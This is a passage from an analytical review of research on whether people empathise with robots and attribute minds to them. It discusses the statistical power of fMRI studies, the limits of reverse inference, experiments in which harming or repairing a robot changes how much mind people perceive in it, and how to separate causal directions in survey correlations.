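A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too few participants. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that matters. The table gives the smallest difference detectable with each sample at that probability, in a single comparison of two responses from the same people at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The unit is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two responses.

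| Study | Participants | Smallest difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, fMRI | 14 | 0.81 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 15 | 0.78 |
| Cross and colleagues | 26 | 0.57 |
| Chin and colleagues | 39 | 0.46 |

The first two studies would therefore often miss anything short of a large difference. The figures are also optimistic, since brain studies need stricter thresholds to account for their many comparisons. At the threshold of 0.0025, the smallest detectable difference for Chin and colleagues rises to about 0.65. They calculated that they had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, although the paper prints the size as *d* = 0.05, presumably a misprint of 0.5.

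To show that two responses are practically equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter and show that their data rule out anything larger. This usually takes far more people than these studies had. Small samples also make positive findings less reliable, because a difference has to look large to reach significance, and chance can make it look larger than it is. The putamen result and the links with personal distress therefore need replication.

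### Why brain activity does not identify a feeling

Researchers often infer that participants felt empathy because a region linked to empathy was active. The inference works only if few other things activate that region. Suppose a region responds to 90% of scenes that arouse empathy and 60% of scenes that are merely startling, and that a scene is equally likely to be either. If the region responds, the probability that the scene aroused empathy rises only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

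This problem particularly affects the pain matrix. Cross and colleagues note that the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the second somatosensory cortex respond to many kinds of striking events, whether or not they involve pain. A robot that jerks backwards as a light comes on is one such event. The right putamen is even less specific to pain, as it is best known for its role in movement.

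*An advantage of bipedal humanoid robot on the empathy generation* goes further and infers empathy without showing robots in pain. In that fMRI study, 30 people watched robots perform cheerful or neutral actions. When the actions were cheerful, a two-legged robot activated the left orbitofrontal cortex more than a wheeled one, and the researchers concluded that people empathise more readily with two-legged robots. But this region also responds to things people find rewarding, so participants may just have enjoyed watching the two-legged robot more.

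### Responses, beliefs and moral judgements

Even a reliable sign of empathy would not show that participants believed the robot was suffering. The "humans in pain" in these experiments were an actor with wires on her head and photographs with a digitally added needle. Participants may well have known that nobody was hurt, and people often respond to convincing displays of pain in films. If the response to a human does not depend on believing that the pain is real, the response to a robot need not either.

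Pain ratings have a similar weakness. Participants who rate a pierced robot at 3 out of 5 may be describing what the picture shows, as they might say a cartoon character looks sad. Cross and colleagues observe that people recognise the emotions a robot expresses but tend to deny that robots can feel, and ask how far this denial affects quick empathic responses. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same film and convincingly telling half of them that the robot has sensors that make it feel pain.

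Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Suzuki, Cross and Chin and their colleagues did not ask participants whether it was wrong to hurt the robot, or give them a chance to prevent it, so their experiments cannot show whether people with a stronger brain response are more concerned about a robot or treat it better. Chin, Haring and Kim write that empathic concern for robots leads people to hesitate before striking one, but they rely on the Hexbug experiment, which recorded no brain activity. Hesitation before striking the Hexbug was associated with empathic concern but not with personal distress, whereas in the fNIRS experiment only personal distress was significantly associated with brain activity.

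## Whether harming or helping a machine changes the mind people see in it

Films of a robot being tortured show how people react to a machine that seems to suffer, but the torture may be partly why the robot seems able to suffer. The dyadic account predicts this, since people who see a wrong should also tend to perceive a victim (dyadic completion).

### A scalpel in the sensors

Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner tested this prediction in five experiments for *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013). In one, people read about George, a social robot that could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear. Some read that a scientist regularly re-oiled George's circuits, while others read that he repeatedly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel because he envied its creator. Those who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and attributed more mind to it in general.

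The same happened with a corpse and with a patient in a vegetative state whose nurse deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* reports that harm led people to credit the victims even with capacities that have little to do with being hurt, such as self-control and planning.

The fifth experiment had the opposite result. People who read that a boss had abused Sharon, a fully conscious woman, thought her less able to feel pain than did people who read that he had behaved normally. Ward and colleagues conclude that harm leads people to see more mind in a victim who seems to have little, and less in one who clearly has a mind. If so, mistreatment would make a robot seem more sensitive only while people still regard it as nearly mindless.

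### Two larger replications

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, suspected that George's emotional abilities had inflated the effect. They repeated the experiment twice, with 429 and then 677 people, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Half of the participants read about the original George, and half about a George with no emotional abilities. In the second experiment, Richardson is the robot's creator and hurts it because its upkeep bores him, which makes it clearer that he means to harm the robot rather than a rival.

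Stabbing raised the robot's perceived capacity for pain in both experiments (*d* of about 0.24 and 0.29). (The *d* values in this section were converted from published *F* statistics, as for the Corion experiments.) The smallest effect in the original paper was 0.38. Even the stabbed George with emotional abilities averaged only 2.95 and 2.73 on a seven-point scale, so harm mostly moved people from strong to milder disagreement that the robot could feel pain. Emotional abilities raised perceived pain much more (*d* of about 0.59 and 0.80), but they did not significantly change the effect of harm.

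Stabbing the robot did not significantly change its average rating across 18 mental capacities (−0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second). Wieringa and colleagues split each change into two parts using mediation analysis, a simple version of the path analysis in the Corion experiments. Harm raised perceived mind through perceived pain (by 0.13 and 0.20 points) and lowered it in some other way (by 0.18 and 0.21). The researchers suggest that people first react to the robot as a victim and then, with time to think, deny it a mind so that the harm seems acceptable.

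A simpler explanation is that the stabbing changed only answers about pain. The analysis splits the stabbing's effect on perceived mind into a part that works through pain and a remainder, which must add up to the total effect of about zero. People who rate a robot's pain highly also tend to rate its other capacities highly, so the analysis treats any rise in pain as raising perceived mind, and the remainder must be negative and about the same size. This pattern would appear even if nobody had denied the robot any mental capacity. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* reports a similar split for likeability, and the same caution applies. Showing the robot in a harmful situation made it more likeable by arousing empathy, but the remaining effect was negative once the analysis accounted for empathy.

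### Burns, tasers and flowers

Readers of these stories learn about the harm and the person who intends it at the same time. In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) showed people pictures of robotic and human-like avatars with or without a facial wound, and asked how much experience and agency the avatars seemed to have. People saw more of a mind in the wounded avatars. According to Wieringa and colleagues, however, the effect was much smaller than the one Ward's team found.

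Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, then varied injury and intention separately. Each of 253 people saw one of eight pictures of a human or robotic avatar with a neutral expression. A hand pointed a taser at the avatar or offered it a flower, and in half the pictures the avatar had a burn on its face.

The burn raised perceived pain and perceived experience. Ratings of pain and experience did not differ significantly between the taser and the flower. This is compatible with dyadic completion, because cruelty and kindness both need a recipient. But every picture included the hand, so the experiment cannot show that either gesture made a difference. The burn may also have raised the ratings simply by bringing pain to mind, without any thought of a wrongdoer.

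The significant results come from human and robotic avatars combined, and the effects on the robot were modest. The burn raised its pain rating by 0.5 to 0.6 points out of seven and its experience rating by 0.2 to 0.3. The burn raised the experience rating of a human avatar offered a flower by 1.3 points. The difference between humans and robots was not significant, but only about 32 people saw each picture, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

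### Repairing a robot

If people infer a victim when they see cruelty, they should also infer a beneficiary when they see kindness. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* tested this with 129 people in Japan, mostly young acquaintances of the research team. They read about HK-12, a relative's broken household robot. Depending on the version of the story, either the reader or the relative repairs it with a screwdriver or just moves it to the next room.

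Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than readers who imagined moving it (*p* = 0.004). The repair made no difference when the relative did it. The researchers suggest that people are more aware of their own good intentions than of somebody else's, and so more readily see the robot as a beneficiary. In the harm experiments, though, reading about somebody else's act was enough to have an effect.

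The table shows which capacities rose in the experiments with published effect sizes.

| Experiment | What happened to the machine | Pain or pleasure | Experience overall | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieringa and colleagues, first | Stabbed, not oiled | Pain rose (*d* ≈ 0.24) | No overall change | No clear change |
| Wieringa and colleagues, second | Stabbed, not oiled | Pain rose (*d* ≈ 0.29) | No overall change | No clear change |
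| Küster and Swiderska | Had a burn (human and robotic avatars combined) | Pain rose (*d* ≈ 0.40) | Rose (*d* ≈ 0.33) | Not measured |
| *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* | Repaired by the reader, not moved | Pleasure rose (*d* ≈ 0.7) | Rise not significant (*p* = 0.087) | Not reported |

The largest figure is the least certain. It depends on the assumption that the four groups were equal in size, and its margin of error is about 0.5 in either direction. Overall, people attribute to the machine the feeling that fits the story. Evidence that they also attribute more thinking to it comes mainly from the 2013 experiments, and the two larger replications did not reproduce that result.

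Imagined help also affected moral concern. Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves granted it more moral rights (*p* = 0.039) and were more reluctant to throw it away (*p* = 0.031). They were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat, but nearly everyone was already very reluctant to do that. In a mediation analysis, perceived pleasure accounted for both effects. But people may instead want to keep something because they have just imagined mending it, and then say that it can enjoy things.

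### Reasons to see less feeling

People who benefit from hurting something have a motive to see less feeling in it. Bastian and colleagues (2012) studied this in people who care about animals but eat them. According to De Freitas and colleagues' summary of the research, such people ease this conflict by playing down an animal's capacity to suffer, feel emotions and anticipate the future. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024) notes that denying these animals a mind also denies them the status of moral patients. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody can observe the inner conflict.

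In the closest test with robots, presenting them as workers in hazardous environments reduced both their perceived understanding of harm and moral concern for them. Because these imaginary robots had minds that matched humans', the lower ratings should not reflect the known limits of today's machines. De Freitas and colleagues expected people to deny robots mainly qualities that nobody can check, such as a soul. But in a preliminary study, 98 people did not rate understanding harm as one of these qualities. Participants may therefore have lowered their ratings for a reason other than guilt, since it would be sensible to build a robot for dangerous work without a full sense of danger.

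Chatbot users can have a similar motive. In the AI Harm Game, most participants maintained that AIs cannot truly feel. Many of them had just taken money to make one display suffering, so they had a reason to say this whether or not they already believed it.

The opposite effects of harm may depend on who is judging. Someone who reads about Richardson gains nothing from the stabbing, while someone who imagines robots doing dangerous work might benefit from that work. This does not explain the case of Sharon, whose abuse did not benefit readers either. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning either the participant or a stranger to harm the robot.

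Edible robots would be another way to test whether harming a machine changes the mind people see in it. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* altered the behaviour of an edible gelatin-based object and examined how the mind people saw in it related to their reluctance to eat it. A future study could tell only half of the participants in advance that they would have to eat the object, to test whether the prospect makes them see less mind in it.

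### What this does to a correlation

A survey could find that people who see more feeling in robots care more about them even if perceived feeling had no effect on moral concern. People who are fond of robots, or have just seen someone hurt one, might object to the harm, and therefore think of the robot as a victim and rate its capacity to feel more highly. People who use robots for unpleasant work and do not want to worry about it might rate that capacity lower.

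Attributing a mind to a machine because it was harmed and denying that a machine has a mind both strengthen the correlation between perceived feeling and moral concern. The first pairs high concern with high perceived feeling, and the second pairs low concern with low perceived feeling.

The size of a correlation does not show the direction of influence either. In the 2021 survey, people who expected future AIs to have more mind also tended to include AIs more in considerations of fairness, with a correlation of 0.58. The effects in each row of the table would produce that correlation. An effect of 0.32 means that raising one rating by one standard deviation directly raises the other by 0.32 standard deviations.

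| Effect of perceived mind on concern | Effect of concern on perceived mind | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

In the last row, each rating influences the other. If the remaining influences on the two ratings are unrelated and equally strong, the correlation is 2*b*/(1 + *b*²), where *b* is the effect in each direction. With *b* = 0.32, this is 0.64/1.10, or 0.58.

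Controlling for age, politics or a liking for science fiction removes influences that affect both ratings, but not the influence of concern on perceived feeling. The coefficients for the 14 AI systems have the same weakness, because a regression gives the same kind of result whichever rating influenced the other.

### Designs that separate the two directions

Random assignment solves the problem for whatever the researchers assign, such as the descriptions of Corion. The harm experiments tested the opposite direction by randomly assigning how the machine was treated and measuring how much feeling people perceived in it. The mediation analyses in both sets of studies lack this protection. Surveying the same people twice would show which rating changed first, although something else could have changed both.

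Wieringa and colleagues came closest to measuring both directions in the same people. They randomly assigned the robot's emotional abilities and its treatment, and each participant rated the robot's capacity for pain and how wrong Richardson's behaviour was.

- **From treatment to perceived feeling.** Participants judged stabbing the robot to be 2.8 points more wrong than oiling it in the first experiment, and 2.4 points more wrong in the second, on a seven-point scale. Perceived pain rose by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. If the whole rise came from the judgement that Richardson was doing wrong, each extra point of wrongness added between 0.10 and 0.17 points of perceived pain.
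- **From perceived feeling to wrongness.** Emotional abilities raised the stabbed robot's perceived pain by 0.9 and 1.2 points. Working back from the published statistics, they made the stabbing seem only about 0.1 to 0.3 points more wrong.

The second effect just missed significance in both experiments (*p* = 0.079 and 0.082 for the test of whether emotional abilities changed the effect of harm). Both results were in the same direction, so together they suggest a small effect (combined *p* of about 0.013). Some of it may come from people who thought oiling an emotional robot was especially kind.

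These figures suggest that perceived feeling and judgements of wrongness influence each other only weakly. But the wrongness question was about Richardson's behaviour, and participants may have answered it mainly based on his character. Stabbing the robot lowered their ratings of how kind and helpful he was (*d* of about 1.5 in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second), an effect several times larger than its effect on perceived pain.

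None of these experiments directly tested the reverse direction, because none varied moral concern itself. Researchers would have to make people care more about a machine without telling them anything about its mind or showing anyone mistreating it. The Hexbug experiment came close by giving people a story about an unnamed object's past, but it did not measure perceived feeling.
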